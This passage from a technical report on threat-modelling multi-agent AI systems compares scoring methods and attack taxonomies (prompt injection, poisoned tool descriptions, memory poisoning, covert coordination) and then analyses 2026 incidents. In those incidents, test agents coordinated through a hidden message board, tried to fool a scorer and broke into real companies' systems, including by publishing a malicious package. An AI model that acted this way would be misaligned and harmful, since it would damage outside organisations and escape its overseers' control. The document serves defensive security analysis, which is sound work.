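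The calculation below uses the example of the converter description that redirects foreign payments. OWASP's ten worked examples don't include an altered tool description, so the calculation borrows a CVSS rating of 7.1 from the nearest one, in which an agent passes on a message that harms the systems behind it but not the agent itself. Because the rating is borrowed, the result is illustrative.

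| Feature of the payments agent | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human sign-off | 1 | The clerk approves the list but not the payment that the agent submits |
| Power of its tools | 0.5 | It has only three tools, though one moves money |
| Control through natural language | 1 | Text determines which tools it calls and how |
| Use of surrounding context | 0.5 | It draws on a narrow set of records |
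| Unpredictability | 1 | No strict limits outside the model |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The new log shows its actions but not its reasons |
| Long-term memory | 1 | The shared memory lasts from one job to the next |
| Changing identity | 0 | It has one fixed login |
| Work with other agents | 0.5 | It takes orders from one orchestrator |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own instructions or tools |

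These add up to 6. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through tool descriptions, so *T* is 0.97, and without the new controls *M* is 1. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.6 × 0.97 ≈ 1.7, and the final score is 8.8. OWASP's bands are low (up to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (above 8.9), so this threat is near the top of the high band.

With AIVSS, the assessor has to consider an agent's specific abilities rather than just enter "likelihood: 2". The score also helps in choosing a remedy. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal, which rates only 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the underlying flaw would barely lower the AIVSS score.

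For the converter, though, most of the 8.8 comes from the borrowed 7.1, which is the input with the weakest support.

An assessor can record confirmation by phone in two ways. The clerk now signs off every payment, so the first feature could drop from 1 to 0, which lowers the score to 8.5. Or the assessor could count confirmation as a strong, tested control and set *M* to 0.67, which lowers it to 5.9. The formula doesn't prevent an assessor from doing both. Two companies with identical assistants could therefore put the same threat in different bands, so each should write down which method it uses.

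*M* can't go below 0.67, however good the controls are, because OWASP reasons that no control fully removes the risk of unpredictable behaviour. OWASP describes the figure as provisional. With a CVSS rating of 7.1, the lowest possible score is 4.8. But if the company takes the converter away from the payments agent, the description can no longer reach that agent, and the analyst should delete the entry instead of scoring it again.

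AIVSS may also be poor at separating serious threats from each other. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS ratings from 2.1 to 9.4, but with no controls in place, AIVSS scores put seven in the critical band and three in the high band. OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking threats by decimals within a band, so a company with six "critical" threats would still have to do most of the ranking itself.

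### Steps 5 and 6: assign the work and keep checking

The register below turns the analysis into jobs, each with one owner.

| Threat | Layers, from entry to harm | Control | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator compromise: a false failure notice causes a double payment | 2 to 7 | A program compares each invoice with the bank's record of past payments | Accounts-payable manager | Resend a paid invoice with a fake failure notice |
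| Sub-agent hijacking: the mail reader reports a false account number | 2 to 7 | A gateway blocks accounts that don't match the supplier database; the clerk confirms by phone | Finance systems engineer | Send invoices with planted instructions and count the wrong payments |
| Tool-ecosystem poisoning: the converter's description changes | 3 to 7 | Pin the version; call the converter from an ordinary program | Developer who installed the converter | Offer a changed version from a private test registry and check that the client refuses it |
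| Sub-agent hijacking: the web researcher leaks invoice data | 2 to 2 | Remove its access to the shared memory | Developer of the assistant | Put a unique marker in the memory and search outgoing web requests for it |
| Someone deletes log entries | 5 to 5 | Store the log where no agent can edit it | IT operations manager | Compare the log with the bank's record every month |

The four-link attack has no row of its own because the gateway and the pinned version already cover it. Its test should use a changed description and a false web page in the same run, because each control might pass when tested alone.

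The company can use the last column to answer threat modelling's fourth question, whether it did a good enough job. The answers hold only until the system changes. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a company adds an agent, tool, model, memory store or outside connection. For this assistant, even a routine update to the converter calls for a new assessment, because it can change the description.

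### The A2A threat model

Three published applications of MAESTRO cover an agent protocol, a network monitor and a code scanner. None compares MAESTRO with another method on the same system.

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) assigns the protocol's parts to MAESTRO's seven layers. Message contents go in layer 2, for example, and Agent Cards in layer 3. The paper gives the weakness, the attacker's method, a risk rating and a list of defences for each threat. For example, it suggests ten defences against a malicious server that poses as a trusted company's, including signed Agent Cards and decoy servers.

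This gives a developer a useful starting list, but little help in deciding what to do first. Six of the nine threats in layers 1 to 4 are rated "high", and the ten defences against the false server are listed without their costs or an order of priority.

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar analysis, with ten threats and two hypothetical cases. In one case, agents from different vendors edit documents together, and in the other, agents in separate departments analyse sensitive data through a central server. The paper examines each case at all seven MAESTRO layers, then covers attacks that cross layers, such as poisoned results that corrupt a model's conclusions.

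The two documents share authors, including MAESTRO's creator, but sometimes place the same threat in different layers. Huang and Habler put impersonation of an A2A server in layer 3, while Habler and colleagues put it in layer 4. The later paper also assigns a poisoned Agent Card to layers 1 and 2. The rule used for the accounts-payable assistant would put it in layer 3, like a poisoned tool description.

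Both analyses are theoretical. They show that MAESTRO can organise the threats to a protocol, but neither measures how often the attacks work or how well the defences stop them.

### The network-monitoring prototype

*Securing Agentic AI* offers more evidence because it reports attacks on a prototype built for the study. The prototype captures network traffic, uses a language model to look for signs of attack and displays the results on a dashboard. The paper lists ten threats and reports tests of two.

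In the first test, they replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets per second, five times over. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but during the attack an update took more than 13. (Another passage describes the delay as growing "about 13 times", which doesn't fit those figures.)

In the second, they added 20 false entries to the agent's history file, each recording a serious attack that had never happened. The agent assessed the threat level as high and captured traffic for much longer than usual. The resulting file was so large that it slowed detection and used up memory and processing power. The paper gives 34 seconds as an example of a normal capture but gives no duration for the poisoned run.

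This second test demonstrates a cross-layer threat well, since false data in layer 2 overloaded the server in layer 4. But the researchers edited the file by hand, so the test doesn't show how an outsider would reach it. They also ran everything on one machine and proposed defences without rerunning the attacks to test them.

The paper's risk scores multiply likelihood, impact and exploitability, each rated from 1 to 3. Poisoning the agent's stored knowledge scored 9, the joint lowest of the ten threats, because the researchers rated its exploitability as low. After the test, they described the same attack as low-effort and high-impact. With high exploitability, it would score 27, the same as the top threat. The low rating might be right for an attacker who has no access to the file, but the paper doesn't explain why the two assessments differ.

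Memory manipulation, supply chain compromise and multi-agent exploitation also have different primary layers in the paper's first mapping than in its risk table.

The researchers argue that STRIDE and PASTA are too static for such agents, but don't apply either framework to the prototype. Both attacks they ran fit STRIDE categories, denial of service and tampering, so an analyst using STRIDE would have had reason to look for them, though perhaps not for the way one led to the other.

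### TITO

The code scanner TITO looks for threats automatically each time a developer changes an agent's software. The Cloud Security Alliance's article on it, which Huang co-wrote, describes a scan of a sample assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats.

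The most serious finding was an exposed API key for the model provider, which any scanner would catch, according to the article. The more interesting one was that a user's message could reach the model and then the tools without a permission check. Four lesser findings were missing checks between components. Each looked minor alone, but together they showed that nothing would interrupt an attack.

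TITO can block a change that introduces a critical threat. It can also report only the threats that a change adds, so developers don't have to reread the same warnings. This is a practical way to carry out step 6, which a busy team would otherwise tend to skip.

A source-code scanner can detect only some threats, however, and TITO concentrates on layers 1 to 3. In the accounts-payable assistant, it might detect that nothing checks the payments agent's requests before they reach the bank. It would probably miss a false note in shared memory or a description that arrives at runtime, because neither is in the company's code. The article also places tools in layer 4, the infrastructure layer, when it traces the attack.

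TITO's developers don't say how many of the nine threats were false alarms or how many real ones the scan missed. They claim that MAESTRO reveals things that STRIDE alone cannot, but they ran the scan with both MAESTRO and an extended version of STRIDE and didn't count each framework's findings separately. MAESTRO is an optional setting in TITO, so they could have run the same scan without it and listed the differences. A scan takes three seconds, so this would be a quick first comparison, though someone would still have to judge which of the extra findings mattered.

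## What other taxonomies call these attacks, and what they miss

These attacks often appear under other names in suppliers' security audits and incident reports. Many of those names come from four lists: MITRE ATLAS (from the US nonprofit MITRE), Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, and two lists published by OWASP. Each list sorts attacks differently, so their labels don't match one to one.

### What each list sorts by

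MAESTRO sorts threats by their place in the architecture. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) groups them by what the agent can do or depends on. The reader answers six questions about a system, and each "yes" adds a group of threats.

| Question about the system | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do agents decide their own steps? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour; T8 untraceable actions |
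| Do they rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
| Do they use tools, commands or outside services? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does the system have to verify identities? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Do they need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human reviewer; T15 manipulating the user |
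| Do several agents interact? | T12 communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

Every answer is yes for the accounts-payable assistant, so the questions don't rule out any threats. They help more with a simpler system, such as a single agent without stored memory, for which an analyst can skip five of the 17 threats.

OWASP first published the list in February 2025 with 15 threats. Version 1.1, from December 2025, also includes T16 and T17. It still contains a passage explaining why supply chain attacks don't need their own entry, although T17 is now that entry. The list leaves threats that aren't specific to agents to OWASP's other guides, so a team that used only this list could overlook an unpatched server.

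The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list of priorities, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. It is a good starting point for a manager who wants to know which risks come first. But the order is the same for everyone, even though a company whose agents have no long-term memory has little reason to prioritise memory poisoning.

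MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance or stealing data, and its techniques are the means of achieving them. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, count 14 tactics in the Spring 2025 release.

This kind of list is most useful for reconstructing an attack. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email steal data without the user clicking on anything. The OWASP Top 10 places it under one entry, Agent Goal Hijack. Nguyen and colleagues break it down into four steps, each of which a defender could try to block: the email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, avoided having its links removed, used images that load automatically, and sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams domain.

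Microsoft's taxonomy sorts attacks by how the system fails. One category is memory poisoning, in which a planted instruction stays in an agent's long-term memory and might, for example, add a hidden recipient to every email. The fake Postmark server did the same harm with a line of code. Both leaks would look the same to the people whose emails were exposed, but stopping the first requires cleaning the agent's memory, while stopping the second requires removing a package.

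### The three attack classes in other vocabularies

The table below gives the nearest entries for each class. The matches in the first OWASP column are based on the definitions and scenarios in OWASP's threat list. The Top 10 matches are based on the summaries in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and in Nguyen and colleagues' paper.

The last two columns use only entries that Nguyen and colleagues mention, so Microsoft may have a name for an attack marked "Not cited". MITRE updates ATLAS continually, so a team should check the Spring 2025 names against the current release before using them in a report.

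| Attack and route | OWASP threat list | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS, Spring 2025 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator compromise:** false status report | T6, T12 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | LLM Prompt Crafting | Not cited |
| Altered goal or instructions | T6; T1 if the change is stored | ASI01; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | LLM Prompt Crafting | Cross-domain prompt injection; memory poisoning |
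| Deception about identity | T9 | ASI07 | Impersonation; Masquerading | Not cited |
| Software takeover | T9 through a stolen agent login; T11 through code an agent runs | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Techniques under the Execution tactic | Not cited |
| **Sub-agent hijacking:** planted content | T2, T6 | ASI01; ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | LLM Prompt Crafting | Cross-domain prompt injection |
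| Poisoned memory | T1 | ASI06 | RAG Poisoning; False RAG Entry Injection | Memory poisoning; targeted knowledge-base poisoning |
| Messages from another agent | T12, T13, T16 | ASI07 | LLM Prompt Crafting | Not cited |
| **Tool-ecosystem poisoning:** description | T16, T17 | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | RAG Poisoning, if agents look tools up in a searchable database | Not cited |
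| Package or update | T17 | ASI04 | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Not cited |
| Result | T6 for hidden instructions; T5 for false values | ASI01 | LLM Prompt Crafting | Cross-domain prompt injection |

Each of the three classes spans several entries in both OWASP lists, and one entry, T6, appears under all three. OWASP defines T6 as altering an agent's planning through prompt injection, compromised data or malicious tools. If an incident report gives only "T6", a defender can't tell whether to delete an email, clear the orchestrator's memory or disconnect a tool.

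The attack on the mail reader fits four entries in OWASP's list. T2 and T6, which both include "agent hijacking", describe what happened to the agent. T12, communication poisoning, describes how the mail reader's false report reached the orchestrator. T15, manipulating the user, describes how the false information fooled the clerk. It also contains the closest match among OWASP's scenarios, in which planted text gets a business assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and a trusting user makes the payment.

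Other placements are harder to guess. A currency converter that returns a false exchange rate matches a scenario under T5, cascading hallucinations, even though the model only repeats the rate it received and invents nothing. An engineer looking for threats from tools would probably not search there.

The same incident can be classified differently. In July 2025, an attacker planted a destructive prompt in the source code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly released it. OWASP's threat list has this under supply chain compromise, while Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the Top 10 uses it as the example of tool misuse. Both labels are defensible, because the attacker corrupted a product in order to misuse its command-line access. The accounts also differ on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues say the assistant executed destructive commands, while OWASP notes that the prompt failed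 to work as intended.

The same entry number can also refer to different threats in different documents. The *Threat Taxonomy* in the community playbook for MAESTRO reuses OWASP's T1 to T15, then adds its own threats, T16 to T47, arranged by layer. OWASP's current list has its own T16, protocol abuse, which is a different threat from the playbook's T16. A threat model that cites either should name the document and its version.

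### A score for 16 frameworks

In a March 2026 response to NIST's request for information, Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out which framework covers the most threats. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, sorted into nine categories. A score of 1 means the framework offers minimal guidance on a threat, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific defence. A framework's "coverage" is the share of threats on which it scores at least 2.

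| Framework | Type of document | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | Several guides to agent security | 65.3% |
| CDAO toolkit | US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Agent threats and controls, by two Amazon Web Services researchers | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attackers' techniques | 52.8% |
| ENISA's framework | General AI security guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
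| GAO framework | US government guide to auditing AI, from 2021 | 40.9% |
| DIU guidelines | Ethical guidelines from a US defence agency | 6.2% |

These are seven of the 16. Nguyen and colleagues count MAESTRO as one of five documents that make up OWASP's agentic work, so it has no score of its own, and the comparison can't show how much of the 65.3% comes from it.

OWASP covers 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%), but only 28 of those have a direct and specific defence. The other 98 have moderate or indirect coverage, which is a generous category. The GAO framework reaches 40.9%, although Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it contains no specific technical controls. ENISA's covers just over half the threats but gives no guidance on prompt injection or on how agents exploit each other's trust. A company that adopted the GAO or ENISA framework would still have to design most of its defences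 itself.

The differences at the top are also small. OWASP leads the two runners-up by six threats, so a few different judgements could change the order. In the workflow category, which is close to orchestrator compromise, MITRE ATLAS has the best average, 2.06. Judging by the paper's other averages, OWASP scored 2.00 there, a difference of one point on one of 16 threats.

Some of the paper's claims don't match its own numbers. The abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but one framework covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover a majority of at least one category. The text also says OWASP leads five categories, while the paper's table shows it leading four, one of them tied with two other frameworks.

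### How the researchers built the yardstick

The 193 threats came largely from a language model. Nguyen and colleagues, who work with the small US organisation Crew Scaler, wrote an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. They then had a model search it for possible threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems did the initial review, and the team organised the results into 193 main items.

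A model used this way can go through thousands of pages and consider combinations that a small team might never get to, but it risks producing plausible threats whether or not they matter. The researchers' prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single models, and a model asked for a difference will usually supply one. In one of the resulting threats, agents split a document differently because Windows and Unix mark line endings differently. This can cause errors, but few defenders would give it high priority.

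Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the threats as plausible attack routes that may not correspond to confirmed weaknesses or real attacks. They were still surveying the literature on the individual threats when they published the scores.

Non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different behaviour, has 34 items, as does data leakage, while injection has seven. Every item counts equally, so a framework gains almost five times as much from covering non-determinism as from covering injection. For the accounts-payable assistant, injection should count for more than non-determinism, because the most likely attack is a planted line in an invoice.

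The same problem affects the five items that no framework covers. Three of them involve two specialised planning methods that the accounts-payable assistant doesn't use. A fourth is a catch-all category for "other" risks from trust between agents, which would be hard for any framework to cover.

The researchers designed the scoring method and also applied it to the frameworks, and their account does not mention a second, independent scorer. However, none of the 16 frameworks is theirs, so they have no obvious reason to favour one. The comparison is good enough to separate guidance written for agents from general AI policies, but the differences among the top three are too small to guide a choice between them.

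A more useful test would start from a company's own threats. The accounts-payable team could take the five threats in its register and search OWASP's list, ATLAS and one other framework for a specific defence against each. That would take perhaps a day, and the result would reflect the system the company runs.

### What OWASP's multi-agent guide left out

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared OWASP's multi-agent guide with research on how groups of agents fail, and proposed 17 additional classes of threat. They judged that the guide omitted ten of these and only partly covered the other seven.

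Four of the gaps directly concern orchestrators and sub-agents. The table compares them with OWASP's two lists from December 2025, which were published after the critique.

| Gap | Example | Nearest later entry | Filled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe delegation | An agent that should only check work inherits permission to carry it out | T3; ASI03 | Mostly |
| Planner overriding a verifier | A planner forces a task through after the checking agent objects | None that fits | No |
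| Goal drift along a chain | Each agent changes the task slightly, and the last does something the user didn't ask for | T7 | Partly |
| Covert coordination | Two agents develop a private signal that gets past a content filter | T13; ASI10 Rogue Agents | No |

**Unsafe delegation** has the best coverage. T3 includes inherited roles, and OWASP recommends blocking agents from passing privileges to each other unless a predefined workflow allows it. T3 assumes an attacker exploits the mistake, but TechRepublic describes ASI03 as including agents that unintentionally reuse or escalate inherited access. Privilege compromise was already among OWASP's original 15 threats, so part of this gap may have existed only in the multi-agent guide.

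**A planner that overrides a verifier** matches none of the 17 definitions in OWASP's threat list. The nearest entries involve a rogue agent or an overwhelmed human, but here both agents are legitimate and the planner has more authority. The Cornell runs that continued after an agent refused suggest that this gap matters in practice. A company can test for the problem by having a verifier object to a harmless task and seeing whether the orchestrator stops.

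**Goal drift** is harder to classify because it can happen without an attacker. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay every invoice due this week except a disputed one. The orchestrator shortens this to "pay this week's invoices", and the payments agent pays the disputed invoice too. T6 includes a scenario in which the plan shifts gradually, but an attacker causes the shift. T7 doesn't require an attacker, but it describes an agent whose own reasoning leads it to a harmful action, whereas each agent in this example acted reasonably on the words it received.

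A user's instructions could presumably lose detail with each rewording, as the worm's instructions did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Sending each agent the clerk's original request along with its own assignment would reduce the risk, and so would using a program to keep the list of disputed invoices.

**Covert coordination** is missing from both lists. T13 includes a compromised agent that spreads malicious logic to others, and ASI10 covers agents that pursue misaligned goals, but neither describes agents that develop a private code while each appears to be doing its job. To counter communication poisoning, OWASP advises requiring several agents to agree before a critical decision, but their agreement is worth little if they are secretly coordinating.

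One defence against covert coordination is to paraphrase every message between agents, which should destroy a hidden signal. But a monitor that rewrites or cleans up messages can also remove a detail that the receiving agent needs, and Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt list this as a separate threat. In the accounts-payable assistant, account numbers and amounts would have to pass through unchanged.

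The critique also has limits. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt try to anticipate possible threats, so they don't estimate how often they occur, and most of their examples are short hypothetical scenarios. Some of the 17 classes overlap. For example, "metric overfitting", in which agents learn to satisfy a test without doing the task, and "evaluation framework failures", in which a flawed test rewards bad behaviour, describe much the same problem.

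Nguyen and colleagues found almost entirely different gaps in OWASP's work, including attacks on graphics hardware and on specialised planning methods. This disagreement is to be expected, because each team compared OWASP's work with its own list of threats. The number of threats counted as missing depends as much on that list as on what OWASP covers.

### One vocabulary or several?

The main argument for a single vocabulary is that it would help organisations communicate. If one company reports an attack as T17 and another reports the same attack as ASI02, nobody can tell from the labels that it happened twice, which makes incidents hard for regulators and insurers to count. Shared terms would also save defenders from learning five lists, and would make two teams less likely to overlook a threat because they use different words for it.

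One argument against combining the lists is that they serve different purposes. An architect deciding where to put a control needs to know the layer. An engineer checking a design needs to know the vulnerability, an investigator needs the attacker's steps, and whoever repairs the damage needs to know what failed. A combined list would have to either choose one of these for each attack or include an entry for every combination. Seven layers and 17 threats would make 119 combinations, even before adding techniques.

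The problems in the translation table come mostly from treating one label as a full description. Separate lists can work together if an incident record has a field for each. For the hijacked mail reader, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the attacker controlled | The mail reader (sub-agent hijacking) |
| Where the attack entered and did harm | MAESTRO 2025, layers 2 and 7 |
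| Weakness | OWASP threat list 1.1, T6 and T15 |
| Attacker's technique | MITRE ATLAS Spring 2025, LLM Prompt Crafting |
| What failed | The payment went to an account that wasn't in the supplier database |

Filling in the record takes a few minutes, and other companies can search it by whichever field they use. Companies need to share a small set of definitions, especially for words such as "hijacked", "compromised" and "rogue", which the lists use in different ways.

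The record also has to cover incidents with no attacker. For the disputed invoice, the first and fourth fields would be empty, and none of the three attack classes would apply, because each depends on what an attacker controls. The field for what failed would still be filled in, and the field for the weakness might be too. A company that records only attacks would have no entry for the payment.

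## The 2026 incidents in which no outsider attacked

Orchestrator compromise, sub-agent hijacking and tool-ecosystem poisoning all involve an attacker outside the system. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported incidents with no such attacker, in which AI agents exceeded their authority on real computer systems while working on tasks their testers had set.

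All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyber attacks, so the incidents don't show how often a company's ordinary agents would do the same. They are still a useful test of whether the terms "orchestrator compromise", "sub-agent hijacking" and "tool-ecosystem poisoning" help when the trouble starts inside the system.

### A message board nobody designed

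ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but they all shared one service, a software store called Artifactory, from which they could install packages.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the incident from the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

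1. On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had found that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents could see their names, so it asked for help in a folder name.
2. Other agents replied in the same way. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to fool it.
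4. On 10 July, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. The next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data. About 700 agents joined the attack.
5. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

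As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents wanted to fool such a scorer, but they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Several agents became orchestrators, though nobody had appointed them. One agent with a large computing budget sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents agreed to wreck their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result.

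The agents also began to sign their messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name.

METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, could answer only seven agreed questions and could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The counts are therefore estimates, but OpenAI's own report describes the same main events.

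### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI traces the agents' habit of leaving each other notes to a task that did not involve hacking. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload the file. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

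On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff allowed the test to continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, blocked the vulnerable paths and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board, with notes in folder names instead of files.

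Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Claude and the real companies

On 30 July, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the production systems of three different organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to the disclosure, which Willison (2026) quotes at length.

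Claude's task was to find a hidden flag on a simulated network. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but internet access was enabled. Fortune (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic's disclosure describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, describes the three cases:

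- **The shared name.** The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude attacked the real one, took credentials and read a production database.
- **The missing package.** A fictional set-up document mentioned a Python package that did not exist. Claude obtained an email address and phone verification, opened an account on the public registry PyPI and published a malicious package. Fifteen machines ran it in roughly an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the package's code sent out that company's credentials.
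- **The missing target.** Claude could not find its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into a real application.

The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noticed the signs but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

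AISI reported its own incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's cyber security testing. This time the model had deliberately been given internet access. It broke a limit on what it was allowed to do online, which a diagram of network connections would not show.

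### Huang's two diagnoses

Huang maps the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents onto MAESTRO and finds that each involves all seven layers. He nevertheless diagnoses them differently.

He reads the OpenAI case as goal pursuit, in which the model (layer 1) sought a high score instead of doing the intended task and broke through the infrastructure (layer 4) to get one. He reads the Anthropic case as an operations failure, in which the infrastructure was open by mistake and the model relied on the test's prompt (layer 5), which described the infrastructure as closed.

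In both cases, the developers had switched off safeguards in layer 6 to measure what the models could do. Huang argues that they could have removed the limits on hacking and still kept a monitor to stop dangerous runs.

A list of affected layers would therefore make the two cases look almost identical. The order of events is more informative. With the malicious package, for example, false data in layer 2 led the agent software in layer 3 to take an action that did harm in layer 7.

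The incidents don't divide neatly into goal pursuit and operations failure, though. OpenAI's and METR's reports show that OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service, and that the access the agents needed to install packages also let them leave messages there. Huang writes that the OpenAI case involved no misconfiguration, but his article appeared on 13 August, before those reports. OpenAI's monitoring had also raised an alarm about the agents' behaviour two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue, although Huang says that neither company's monitoring detected anything.

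On the Anthropic side, a wrong prompt cannot fully explain a model that recognised a real system and carried on.

This affects which remedies to choose. The two easiest that Huang proposes are to check before each run that the agent cannot reach unlisted internet addresses, and to generate the prompt and the firewall rules from the same file. Either would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem. He thinks the easiest controls would also have stopped most of the OpenAI attack, but OpenAI already blocked direct internet access, and its agents got out through a service they were allowed to use, so a check before the run could easily have passed.

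Huang's proposal for automatic stops is more relevant to OpenAI, because the 27 June alert was about agents scanning the network, which is close to one of his triggers for ending a run.

### Answers or the scorer?

Huang says the OpenAI agents broke out because the benchmark's answer key was outside their network. OpenAI likewise says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But METR concludes they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

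METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most were interested in both. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

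METR's account explains why agents that could already calculate their flags kept going. They might still have wanted a solution that looked legitimate, so the answer-key account is probably incomplete rather than wrong. Defenders would not have ended the agents' interest in the scorer by moving the answers somewhere safer, but they would have weakened both motives by removing the impossible tasks.

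### How far the three names stretch

| Attack class | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator compromise | A few agents decided what many others worked on | OpenAI had set up no orchestrator for anyone to compromise |
| Sub-agent hijacking | Messages drew legitimate agents away from their assigned tasks | The senders were fellow agents, and many of the readers already had the same aim |
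| Tool-ecosystem poisoning | Claude published a malicious package, and OpenAI's agents put a false software image in Artifactory under a trusted name | The culprits were agents under test (OpenAI found no sign that anything ran the false image) |

Tool-ecosystem poisoning fits best because the category depends mainly on what someone corrupts. The owners of the fifteen machines needed the same defences they would need against a criminal's package.

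The older terms also describe the routes well. In Triedman and colleagues' notation, OpenAI designed its test with an empty set of connections, *C*, and the agents added connections through Artifactory. Threat modellers who treated Artifactory as a trust boundary could have predicted that route, because every agent could write there and read what others had written.

The terms are much less useful for explaining why hundreds of agents used the route together. The four questions for sorting a suspected hijacking even give a misleading answer. The fourth is whether an attacker caused the agent to depart from its job. For the OpenAI agents the answer is no, so the incident counts as plain error, like a misread digit. But many of the agents knew what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

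Some of the 17 threat classes that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed in 2025 come closer:

- **Metric overfitting** describes the OpenAI agents' attempts to get a passing score without completing the task.
- **Evaluation framework failures** describes the training that rewarded agents for getting around their limits.
- **Emergent covert coordination** fits in part. The agents did invent their own conventions, but they wrote mostly in abbreviated English. The channel was hidden, so paraphrasing the messages on the official channels would not have helped.
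- **Emergent insider threats** also fits in part. The trouble arose inside the system, but Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe agents that attack each other, and these mostly cooperated.

They also proposed a class for AI-driven manipulation of open-source maintainers. The OpenAI agents came close to something similar when one considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent, and according to METR, the agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds.

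None of the 17 classes closely matches the Anthropic incidents, in which people gave an agent a false description of where it was.

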